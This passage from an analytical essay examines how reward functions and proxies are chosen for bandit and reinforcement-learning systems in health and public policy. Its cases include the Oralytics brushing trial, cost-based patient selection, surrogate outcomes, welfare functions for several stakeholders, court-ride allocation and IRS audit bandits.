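For example, a woman with an average score of 120 might have received messages at the last seven decision times but not at the seven before. Her Ā is 0.63, so another message would subtract 100 from the reward. If she gets one and brushes for 150 seconds, 10 of them too hard, Q is 140 and R is 40. If she would have scored 120 without the message, R would have been 120, because nothing is subtracted when no message is sent. The bandit learns not to send the message, although it would have added 20 seconds to this session. If the seven messages had come in the first half of the week instead, Ā would be 0.37 and nothing would be subtracted, so sending another would give the higher reward, 140 rather than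 120.

At these weights, the penalty is closer to a ban than to a trade-off. For someone above both 111 and 0.8 it is 200, more than the highest possible score, so no improvement in the session could outweigh it. The bandit can only approximate the jumps in the penalty because it uses a linear model, in which the estimated benefit of a message changes in a straight line with recent brushing and recent messages.

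Trella and colleagues assume that a message never harms the brushing session it precedes, so the penalty C is a rough substitute only for the later fatigue that a bandit ignores. They still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality, Q, so a higher reward, R, is not an improvement unless people also brush better.

To choose the weights, the team simulated the trial using data from 13 people in an earlier study. For each person, the team fitted a model that randomly generates whether a session takes place and then a score for it. None of the 13 had received messages, so the team had to assume how large a message's effect would be. After too many messages, a simulated user's responsiveness fell to 80%, 50% or zero, depending on the version of the simulation. It recovered if the app had cut back on messages by the check a week later. The team ran each version 100 times for every pair of weights,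 with 72 users and 140 decisions per user.

Having no cost gave the worst results in every version, for both the average user and the user at the 25th percentile. The best weights varied, and were higher when tired users stopped responding completely. For users at the 25th percentile, ξ₁ = 0 was best, because people who brush badly rarely reach 111. Setting both weights to 100 was a compromise.

The finding that some cost is better than none is weaker than it looks, because the simulated users tire of messages under exactly the conditions in which C applies, with the same thresholds of 111, 0.5 and 0.8. A bandit that learns to avoid those conditions should do well in such a simulation. Only a test with real people can show whether they tire of messages at those thresholds, or at all.

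### What the trial showed

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics enrolled for 70 days each. An engineering fault made seven patients' data unusable, leaving 72. In simulations fitted to the remaining data, participants averaged a score of about 70, so most of the room for improvement was far below the cap.

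The team tested whether the bandit had learned anything in 16 situations. For each one, they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where messages had no benefit in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The bandit had learned that messages help in the evening if a person has been brushing badly (a score of about 28), has received few messages and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that messages don't help in the morning if a person's brushing score has averaged about 100, they have received messages 45% of the time and they opened the app the day before. In another situation, the apparent benefit was probably due to chance, because the simulations with no benefit produced much the same pattern.

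These results show that the bandit learned something about its surrogate reward, which is not quite the same as brushing. A person who averages 100 and gets messages 45% of the time is below all three thresholds, so C should be zero. But a linear model can carry over the effect of costs from similar situations, and we can't tell from the estimates how much of the advice against sending messages comes from those costs.

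Message timing also relied on a proxy. Participants named their usual brushing times before the trial, and the system never updated them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which reuses the trial's data, points out that such times can come to differ from when people actually brush.

Trella and colleagues left the planned analysis of health effects to later work, and no result seems to have appeared by October 2026. A follow-up trial may not settle whether Oralytics makes teeth healthier either. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* that it would compare Oralytics with standard care, with overall dental health as the primary outcome. What appears to be the same trial is now registered with a different primary outcome, which is how well people keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing through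 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence Randomized Controlled Trial*. DecenTrialz's page of the same title lists 230 planned participants and an end date of September 2027.

Better brushing habits may not lead to healthier teeth. *Parent-Targeted Oral Health Text Messaging for Underserved Children Attending Pediatric Clinics* describes a trial of text messages for parents in which examiners checked the children's teeth over 24 months and parents reported the family's habits. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reports that the messages raised the odds of using fluoride toothpaste (odds ratio 1.46) but had no effect on the children's tooth decay. Parents may have overstated the change in their habits, or the change may have been real but too small to prevent decay. Oralytics' sensors guard against overstatement, but they cannot show whether an extra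 20 seconds of brushing protects teeth.

### Health costs and health needs

Software used by American health systems and insurers shows how much harm the wrong target can do, even when it is measured precisely. The software picked patients with complex needs for programmes that offered more nursing support and appointments. It did this by predicting each patient's future medical costs, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

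*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. When the researchers simulated giving places to sicker patients until the gap in health closed, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

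The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a label that combined health and cost on a national set of patients. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

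The software made predictions and was not a bandit, but choosing a reward involves the same decision as choosing a label. The better label was still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses. Zhao also warns that in systems that act repeatedly, giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it less again.

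### Why correlation is not enough

Cost correlated with need, as most plausible proxies correlate with the goals they replace. But a correlation describes people before anyone acts on the proxy. A designer needs to know how the outcome changes when the system changes the proxy.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example in medicine. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. Before randomization, patients tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats decreased could continue, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate outcome. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results after an average of ten months.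 Of 755 patients on the two drugs, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

In the simplest case, the effect of an action on the outcome is

ΔY = β ΔS + D,

where ΔS is the action's effect on the surrogate, β is how much the outcome improves for each unit of change in the surrogate, and D is whatever the action does to the outcome by other routes. The drugs had a large ΔS and a harmful D, because they could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms. β may also have been close to zero. If extra beats are just a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them does nothing for the damage. A strong correlation between S and Y is compatible with both problems.

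In the surrogate paradox, an action improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though people with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The clinic's clicks and attendance are an example.

Lee and colleagues built a simulation to produce the paradox. Each user's proxy was the true outcome plus noise and a message-specific bonus, which was largest for the worst message. The correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across users but −1 across message averages. A policy that maximized the proxy settled on the worst message and achieved half the true outcome that random choice did. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each action's average reward with its average outcome, and rejecting the reward if actions with higher average rewards clearly tend to have lower average outcomes.

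One of Lee and colleagues' own tests suggests that this check can also pass a proxy that leads to poor choices. They used public data on seven types of forest, with one action for each type and a correct classification as the outcome. The proxy was a classifier's confidence, which they distorted by giving rare types more weight in training, a common adjustment. With the weighting exponent at 2, choosing by the proxy was 27% worse than always picking the best single action, yet the correlation across actions was still +0.21. It became significantly negative only at an exponent of 3. These results support Lee and colleagues' position that a pass only justifies a live test.

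### Outcomes that arrive late

When the outcome takes weeks or years to appear, a team can wait for it, train on one early signal, or combine several early signals into a prediction of it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) develops a method of the same name for making this prediction when an experiment has recorded only early measures so far. The method also needs older records that contain both the early measures and the final outcome.

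1. In the older records, estimate h(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average final outcome among people with early measures s.
2. Calculate h for each person in the experiment.
3. Take the difference in average h between the treated and untreated groups as the estimate of the long-term effect.

The researchers tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. The test is encouraging, but the researchers could confirm that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results, which a team with a new programme would not have.

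The index assumes surrogacy, meaning that the action affects the outcome only through the early measures. In the equation above, D has to be zero. It also assumes that the relationship in the older records still holds in the experiment. The clinic example shows what happens when surrogacy fails. Suppose the clinic has only ever sent message X. Its records show that 15% of patients who click attend, and 2.5% of those who don't. The index for each message is then

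X: 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 5%
Y: 0.12 × 15% + 0.88 × 2.5% = 4%

and the clinic keeps X. But message Y actually brings in 8% of patients, because it raises attendance among people who click and people who don't. Adding another early measure, such as whether patients confirm their appointment, would help if it captured that effect.

Bandit designers sometimes assume that the final result no longer depends on the action once an intermediate signal is known. *Nonstationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* describes a model of this kind. The system can then learn from signals that arrive immediately, but it has no protection against an action that affects the final result in ways the signal doesn't capture.

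An early reward also has to give the bandit enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues propose five checks before launch, in a fixed order, using records in which each message went out at random:

- Alignment. Do actions with a higher average reward also have a better average outcome?
- Choice of tool. Does a contextual bandit do better than sending everyone the best single message?
- Learnability. How fast can a bandit find the best policy for this reward?
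- Reliable estimates. Are the uncertainty intervals correct, given that any fixed choice of messages matches only about 1/K of the records if there are K messages?
- Delay. How long will it take to get a trustworthy result?

The learnability check gives a good reason to use frequent signals. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards with the same best policy, one given after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. When the bandit trained on all the data at once, both rewards led to the best policy. When it learned step by step, as it would in use, the frequent reward was ahead by 50 percentage points early on. In a ten-week trial, a good reward that the bandit receives every day could therefore be more useful than a perfect one it rarely receives.

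The check on the choice of tool helps avoid crediting personalization for gains it did not produce. In a simulation where tailoring messages to individuals could not help, the contextual bandit still beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned to avoid the weaker messages. A much simpler system could also do this.

Delays add up because the team has to wait for the reward, then for enough updates, then for the final outcomes of the people treated. When the reward took 14 days to arrive, a simulated bandit had not settled on a policy within 60 days. Adding users lets a team detect smaller effects but doesn't make anyone's outcome arrive sooner.

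Lee and colleagues later used the checks to choose the reward for a new test at the marketplace. Data from a randomized share of the traffic suggested that a one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom by their results after 25 days, but the data were too sparse to rank the messages with confidence. The new system brought no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar for any reward to matter. Their evidence shows that the checks can catch bad rewards. It does not yet show that using the checks leads to better outcomes, because they have not run a randomized comparison between a reward chosen with the checks and one chosen without them.

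### Deaths or milestones

In intensive care, survival is arguably the most valid outcome, but it makes a sparse reward. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system for treating sepsis, learned from past hospital records with a reward based on deaths within 90 days. Each patient supplies one yes-or-no result for a series of decisions about fluids and drugs, and the algorithm has to work out which decisions mattered. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, argue that an algorithm trained on such a reward will exploit any shortcut in the data, including quirks in how the data were generated. Zhao notes problems with more convenient measures too. Length of stay can reward discharging patients too early, and adherence doesn't measure whether the treatment is any good.

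Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude think chronic disease is better suited to reinforcement learning. A patient with diabetes or high blood pressure can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a year, with regular measurements in between. Their tiered reward is based on how soon the patient reaches a series of milestones, ending with control of the disease. Control means a reading below 130/80 for high blood pressure, and an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) below 7% for type 2 diabetes. They suggest counting patients with high blood pressure as stalled if they make no progress within about eight weeks, and subtracting a small penalty for every further week.

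The tiers follow the ACCESS Model, a payment scheme from the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services that sets targets for "minimum improvement" and "control". Singh and colleagues claim that their weights therefore "inherit external validity from a payer-published, contractually-binding structure".

That claim doesn't hold up. External validity concerns whether a finding applies to other people and settings, while a contract only shows what a payer has agreed to pay for. Neither establishes construct validity, which would require evidence that patients who reach the milestones sooner have fewer strokes or live longer. Payers also choose targets for other reasons, such as how easy they are to audit and how much they will cost. Insurers cared about health costs too, and measured them accurately, but that didn't make costs a valid measure of health. Tying payment to the measure may even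 weaken it, since clinics then gain from improving the number whether or not patients benefit (Goodhart's law).

Blood pressure and blood sugar are much better proxies for health than cost is, but the clinical trial evidence for them has limits. The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, compared two blood sugar targets in about 10,250 people with type 2 diabetes. In the group aiming for an HbA1c below 6%, 257 people died, compared with 203 in the group aiming for 7.0 to 7.9%. Singh and colleagues use a less strict target and adjust it for frail patients and those at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. But a reward for reaching control quickly still favours raising drug doses sooner, so the designers would need to count falls and episodes of low blood sugar separately.

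The simulation compares training methods on invented patients and doesn't test whether the milestones are valid. Giving more weight to the decisions of more capable clinicians improved diabetes results, measured by time to control, by 15 percentage points. A real test could separate the learning signal from the target, as Oralytics does, by training the system on the milestones and judging it by strokes, hospital admissions and deaths.

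## Combining the goals of several stakeholders

People who agree on a valid measure of health can still disagree about whose health should count. For example, an insurer, a clinic and a patient can all accept blood pressure as the measure but want different patients to get a nurse's time first. A learning system needs a single ranking of policies, so someone has to combine the stakeholders' goals.

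*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) defines a stakeholder as "any real or symbolic entity that is influenced by the decisions". By that definition, every mother enrolled with ARMMAN is a stakeholder, including those who never get a live call, because calling one mother means another goes without a call. Health workers and funders are stakeholders too. People who leave no data, such as women without a phone, are the easiest to overlook.

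The team then has to decide how much each party's benefit counts. It can learn from data how many extra weeks of listening a call produces among low-income mothers and among older mothers, but whether a week gained by one is worth two gained by the other is a moral judgement that data cannot settle. Choosing equal weights is also a moral judgement, and it could mean equal weight for each mother or for each group. If one group has 900 mothers and the other has 100, giving the two group averages equal weight makes each mother in the smaller group count nine times as much as a mother in the larger one.

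### Three welfare functions

A welfare function turns the benefits to several people or groups into one score. The utilitarian rule adds the benefits up, the Nash rule multiplies them, and maximin (also called the egalitarian rule) uses only the smallest. Suppose three policies bring the following average benefits to two groups of equal size:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
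|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. None of the three dominates another, so Pareto optimality doesn't determine which to choose.

Moving from A to B lowers group 1's benefit from 10 to 7 and raises group 2's from 2 to 4.5. The sum falls because group 1 loses 3 points and group 2 gains only 2.5. The product depends on proportional changes. Group 1 keeps 70% of its benefit and group 2 gets 2.25 times as much, so the product rises because 0.7 × 2.25 is more than 1. Maximin depends only on the benefit to the worst-off group, so C would still rank above B even if B gave group 1 a benefit of 700.

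The three rules belong to one family, the generalized mean,

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ) / 2)^(1/p),

where u₁ and u₂ are the benefits. Setting p = 1 gives the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the square root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In this example, B comes first for every p from about 0.8 down to about −5.9, so a team that can't agree on an exact p may still agree on B.

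A weighted sum can also select any of the three policies. If a point for group 2 counts k times as much as a point for group 1, A has the highest sum when k is below 1.2, B when it is between 1.2 and 4, and C when it is above 4. These thresholds depend on which policies are available, so a weight that reproduces maximin here may not do so if a fourth policy is added.

Each rule also relies on a different comparison between the groups. If an analyst rescales group 2's benefits so that each counts double, B now has the highest sum (16) and the highest minimum (7), but the order of the products stays the same. Only the sum and the minimum therefore depend on a common scale. The product does need an agreed zero, however. If group 2 starts out 10 points better off and the team compares total well-being instead of gains, the policies become (10, 12), (7, 14.5) and (5, 15), and A has the highest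 product and the highest minimum.

### Harsanyi and Arrow

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational planner has to score options by a weighted sum of individual utility scores. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility score can represent them, and that the planner's preferences obey the same axioms. It also assumes that the planner considers two options equally good whenever every individual does.

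A coin toss shows what a planner gives up by using another rule. Suppose the toss gives two groups benefits of either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the alternative is (1, 1) for certain. Each group expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A planner who applies maximin to the final outcomes scores the toss at 0 whichever way it lands, and picks (1, 1) against the wishes of both groups. A planner who applies maximin to expected benefits accepts the toss, but values it at 5 while valuing each of its possible results at 0, which violates the independence axiom. Maximizing the product of the groups' benefits has the same problem.

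The theorem doesn't supply the weights. The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone compares what a unit is worth to different people. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes.

In the best-known reply, Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the planner need not obey the independence axiom when fairness favours a lottery, as with Ana, Ben and the ventilator. This seems right for a single ventilator, but it matters less for a system that gives each person many small chances, because each person then tends to receive close to the amount they could expect.

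Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem uses less information, only how each person ranks the options. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too, and the group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that any rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

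Arrow's conditions exclude information about how much people gain or lose. In the example, group 1 ranks the policies A-B-C and group 2 ranks them C-B-A. The rankings would be the same whether B gave (9.9, 4.9), nearly ideal for both groups, or (5.1, 2.1), nearly the worst for both. A rule based only on rankings has to treat these two cases alike.

The main reply to Arrow's impossibility theorem, developed by Amartya Sen, is to let the rule use benefits that can be compared across stakeholders. Maximizing the sum of benefits and maximizing the smallest benefit (maximin) then both meet Arrow's other conditions. A reward designer who works with numerical benefits has already assumed that they are comparable, often without noticing. Someone then has to defend the claim that one point represents the same amount of benefit for each group.

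### Priorities for health calls in India

A health worker at ARMMAN may want to change who gets calls, for instance to favour low-income mothers and older mothers. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Social Choice Language Model, which turns such a request, written in ordinary language, into a reward function for a restless bandit. Raising the reward for a group's engagement raises its members' Whittle indices, and so their chances of a call.

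Even a short request to prioritize older and poor mothers is ambiguous. One reward function might count engagement only for mothers who are both older and poor. Another might count it once for each description that fits, so that a mother who is only older counts once and a mother who is both counts twice.

The first component, the generator, uses a language model (Gemini Pro) to write four candidate reward functions as code. A simulator estimates how much each candidate would help mothers in different income, education and age groups. The language model picks the candidate that best fits the request and uses it as the starting point for four more. Five rounds produce 20 candidates.

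An earlier system also let the language model make the final choice. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes chose a reward function that another candidate beat for both groups, or one that strongly favoured one group and harmed the other. In their own system a separate program, the adjudicator, makes the choice:

1. It splits the request into clauses, such as "favour low-income mothers" and "favour older mothers".
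2. It scores every candidate on every clause, by simulating the resulting calls and calculating the percentage change from the default policy. A faster version asks a language model for a rating from 1 to 5.
3. It combines each candidate's scores with the sum, the product or the minimum, whichever the user has selected, and returns the candidate with the highest result.

Verma and colleagues tested the system on simulated programmes with 2,100 mothers, 210 calls per round and 12 rounds. They used ARMMAN's records for the mothers' characteristics and for how much they listened when they weren't called. The records included too few live calls to estimate their effect reliably, so the researchers generated the effects artificially. Across 12 two-part requests and 15 simulated programmes, the adjudicator with simulated scores beat the purely language-model methods on both the total gain and the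 smaller of the two groups' gains, whichever welfare function it used. Maximin gave more balanced results in individual cases, and the product did slightly worse than the sum. Ratings from a language model did worse than simulated scores but still beat the older methods.

Favouring some mothers can also take calls away from mothers not mentioned in the request. In one case, favouring low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated ones. In the earlier system, adding an instruction not to disturb other groups lowered an index of unintended shifts only from 0.30 to 0.28, while the summed gain for the favoured groups fell from 6.8% to about zero. With the adjudicator, which scored the instruction as a separate clause, the index fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, though that rise may be noise.

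These results make a good case for not letting the language model make the final choice, but they don't show that the system represents stakeholders fairly. Verma and colleagues describe the clauses as voters and the reward functions as candidates, but the user writes the clauses. Mothers don't vote themselves, and a group that nobody mentions has no vote unless the user adds a clause to protect it. The researchers also wrote the test requests themselves, by combining high and low values of income, education and age.

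The scale of the scores also matters. Percentage changes work with the sum and the minimum, but the product makes sense only for positive scores. For example, two losses of 10% multiply to +0.01, the same as two gains of 10%. A team using the product must first shift the scores to make them all positive, and the size of the shift can change which candidate wins.

Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor α of the truth, the chosen candidate loses at most 1 − α² of the best achievable welfare, or 19% when α is 0.9. The guarantee covers only noise in the scores for the clauses that the user wrote.

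### Rides to court

One way to set weights is to ask people what they would give up. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) tried this for a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. To prevent the most missed dates, a public defender's office would rank clients by how much a ride raises their chance of appearing, per dollar spent. This favours people who live near the courthouse. Using records from Santa Clara County, California, and assuming that everyone who gets a ride appears, the paper estimated that a budget of $50,000 a year would be split into an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

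They then asked 297 Americans to choose among five ways of dividing a ride budget in an invented county. The county had equal numbers of Black and White clients, and the Black clients lived farther from court. All five options were Pareto optimal. Most respondents gave up some court appearances so that the county would spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose close to equal spending on average, but opinions varied widely within each party.

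The survey may overstate support for exactly equal spending because that was option C, the middle of five, and it stayed in the middle when the researchers randomly reversed the order. The wording may also have affected the answers. For an earlier version of the paper, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 people how to divide rides instead of money, and the average answer was to give Black clients about half the rides. Equal rides and equal spending are different policies when one group lives farther away. Respondents seem to have favoured equality in whichever quantity they were asked about.

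The objective that the system maximizes in the simulations is

U(π) = E[Y] − λ Σ_g | E[cost | group g] − E[cost] |,

where Y is 1 if a client appears in court and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of unequal spending. At λ = 0.004, each dollar by which a group's average spending departs from the overall average counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients. The published paper gives this value in its table of spending gaps, but its description of the simulation gives 0.0006, which would make the price 0.6 appearances. The earlier version uses 0.004 throughout. Few stakeholders would notice anything wrong with either number, although one makes inequality almost seven times as costly as the other. A team that wants people to check its weights should state them as trade-offs, such as four appearances for a dollar.

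For each type of client, the policy gives a probability for each kind of help. A linear program, a standard optimization method, finds the probabilities that maximize U within the budget. In the earlier version, the researchers prove that finding the best policy is intractable in general if the utility function can take any form, so they use absolute differences, which keep the calculation fast. But absolute differences also give every dollar of a gap the same weight. Narrowing a gap from $3 to $2 is worth as much as narrowing it from $1 to nothing, which some stakeholders may not accept.

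When a programme starts, nobody knows whom rides help most, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues combined the linear program with a contextual bandit. In their simulation, each client could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. Before each decision, the bandit updated its estimates from earlier clients' results, solved the linear program again and acted on the solution. Over 2,000 runs with 1,000 clients, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB), a method based on optimistic estimates, lost less utility during learning than random assignment did. The fairness term needs no extra data, because a policy's spending on each group can be calculated from the policy and the known costs.

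The penalty reduced the spending gap without closing it. Under UCB, Vietnamese clients received $2.21 less than the $5 average, compared with $3.36 less without the penalty. Whether the remaining gap is fair enough depends on λ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues justify their λ by the balance it produces and don't derive it from the survey, so they demonstrate elicitation and learning separately. The survey also didn't target the public defender's clients, who would bear the consequences. The researchers add that the law often stops agencies from using race in such decisions.

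### A reward function for each party

Both of these systems express a planner's preferences in one objective. Vineis and colleagues instead give each party its own reward function, which scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. In their lending test, the parties are a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The system can recommend a loan, a smaller loan or a refusal, and the applicant may repay all, some or none of the money.

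For each action, a model predicts the probability of each outcome, and the system uses these probabilities to calculate each party's expected reward. A compromise rule then selects the action. Vineis and colleagues test maximin, versions of the Nash product, and two other rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule aims to give each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The other rule picks the action closest to an ideal point where every party gets its best result.

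The system chooses a compromise rule by testing all the candidates on past data. It scores each one on measures such as accuracy, profit and equal treatment of demographic groups, then adds up the scores using weights that the user provides. It uses the rule with the highest total to make recommendations. The system therefore aggregates twice, first across the stakeholders and then across the measures, and the stakeholders may have no say in how the measures are weighted.

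In the lending test, strategies built only on predictions tended to be accurate but did worse on equal treatment, while the compromise rules were more balanced. More data and better models raised accuracy and profit for strategies with a single objective, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared with the other strategies, as one would expect if the stakeholders disagree about values rather than facts.

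Putting every party on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the comparison between people that Arrow excluded and Harsanyi's weights require, though Vineis and colleagues treat the scaling as harmless. For an applicant, the distance from 0 to 1 may be the difference between having a home and losing it, while for the bank it may be a small profit on one loan among thousands. The common scale makes these two ranges equally important.

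The grades are also rescaled so that the best strategy on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This means that adding a strategy that is worse than another on every measure can change the winner. Suppose profit has a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4. Strategy P earns 100 with a fairness of 0.6, and strategy Q earns 90 with a fairness of 0.8. With only these two, P wins by 0.6 to 0.4. A third strategy, R, earns nothing and has a fairness of 0.7. R is worse than Q on both measures, but adding it raises Q's profit grade from 0 to 0.9, and Q then beats P by 0.94 to 0.6. Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on those two rules out this reversal. Using fixed reference points for each measure would prevent it.

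The framework assumes that parties report their preferences honestly. If group 2 in the earlier example doubled its reported benefits, the utilitarian choice would move from A to B, and the group's real benefit would rise from 2 to 4.5. Under maximin, the same exaggeration would move the choice from C to B and lower the group's real benefit by half a point.

The participatory framework has not yet involved any real stakeholders. Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions from assumptions about typical banks, applicants and regulators, and added random noise. They did the same for a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent in a second test, about home visits to infants. They acknowledge the danger of "participation washing", in which consultation gives a system legitimacy without giving anyone power over it. Their tests show that the calculation works, but do not show whether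 real stakeholders would recognize the assumed preferences as their own.

### Choosing whom to audit

Tax audits add the goal of producing accurate public information, which belongs to no particular taxpayer. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population, which it put at $441 billion in 2019. It currently does these jobs separately, auditing about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year for the estimate and suspicious returns to recover money.

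*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) combines the two goals in its title in a single bandit. Each tax return is an arm, and the reward is the extra tax that an audit finds. If the bandit audits only the returns with the highest predicted rewards, it collects little data on ordinary taxpayers, and its population estimate becomes biased.

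Adaptive Bin Sampling groups tax returns by predicted reward and picks from the higher groups more often, but gives every return a known chance of selection. The population estimate then weights each audit result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance of an audit counts as 50 returns. This removes the bias caused by auditing some groups more often. Raising the chances for high-risk returns brings in more money but makes the estimate less precise.

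The researchers simulated 600 audits a year using random audit data from 2006 to 2014. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate over repeated runs, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation. "No change" means an audit found less than $200.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted reward | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
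| Highest predicted reward, with some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 1 | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 2 | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The last four methods' revenues differ only within the margin of error, but their estimates are harder to rank. Combining bias and spread into a typical (root-mean-square) error gives about 10% for the third method and 31% for the fourth, so the third method's estimate, though biased, is likely to be closer to the truth in any single run. Henderson and colleagues still call estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. They cite 2018 federal guidelines that asked for statistically valid estimates, and say that unbiasedness remains an IRS priority. Averaging over several years reduces only the random errors, which is a good reason to prefer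 unbiased estimates. But that preference is a choice about what public statistics are for, and a team that only wanted to minimize the error would have preferred the third method to the fourth.

The objective of the bandit that selects tax audits does not include fairness between taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues measured fairness afterwards, and take no position on what a fair distribution of audits would be. Methods that found more unpaid tax generally audited people with higher incomes and audited fewer people who owed nothing. The goals were compatible in this case, but the objective does not ensure that they will remain so if patterns of tax evasion change.

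The choice of algorithm also affected who was audited. UCB selected people with higher incomes than a method that picked the highest predicted rewards, without finding more tax. UCB favours uncertain options, and predictions were less certain for high earners, so it shifted audits towards them even though no stakeholder had asked for this.

### Disagreement and the Pareto set

A common objection to all these methods is that a single score hides the disagreement between stakeholders. Suppose half the residents of a county think that a point for group 2 should count the same as a point for group 1, and the other half think it should count five times as much. The first half prefer policy A and the second half prefer C. The average weight is three, which selects B, a policy that is nobody's first choice. A county where everyone agreed on a weight of three would also get B. The two counties' objectives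 would look identical, although an election could overturn the one in the divided county. The survey on court rides found this kind of spread in weights, which a single λ cannot show.

Defenders of these methods can reply that designers should present the Pareto set and leave the choice to people who are accountable for it. This is practical in the tax study, where moving from setting 1 to setting 2 gives up about $1 million over nine years and cuts the spread of the estimate from 31.0% to 24.5%. An official can decide whether that trade-off is worth it, and legislators can ask the official to explain the decision.

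Presenting the Pareto-optimal policies for someone to choose from works well when there are few objectives and an identifiable person or body makes the choice. It works less well as the number of stakeholders grows. If 20 candidate policies had scores that were unrelated across objectives, about 4 would be Pareto optimal with two objectives and about 11 with four. Someone then has to draw up a shortlist, which reflects unstated weights on the objectives.

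The set also contains only the options and measures that the designers included. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might prevent more jail time than free rides would, but that option isn't among the ways to divide a ride budget. The person who chooses from the set may also be accountable to the wrong people. For example, a health worker who selects a reward function answers to ARMMAN rather than to the mothers who stop getting calls.

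Choosing from the Pareto set still requires aggregating the stakeholders' goals, but it can move that decision to a place where others can challenge it. This works only if the record includes the alternatives and the spread of opinion as well as the final weights. In the example, the record would show that group 1 loses 3 points and group 2 gains 2.5 when B is chosen over A, and that half the residents opposed the exchange.

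## Writing and tuning a reward function by hand

Even when stakeholders agree on what to measure and how to weigh it, an engineer has to turn that agreement into code. Researchers get little practice at this. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on standard benchmarks that come with a reward function, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

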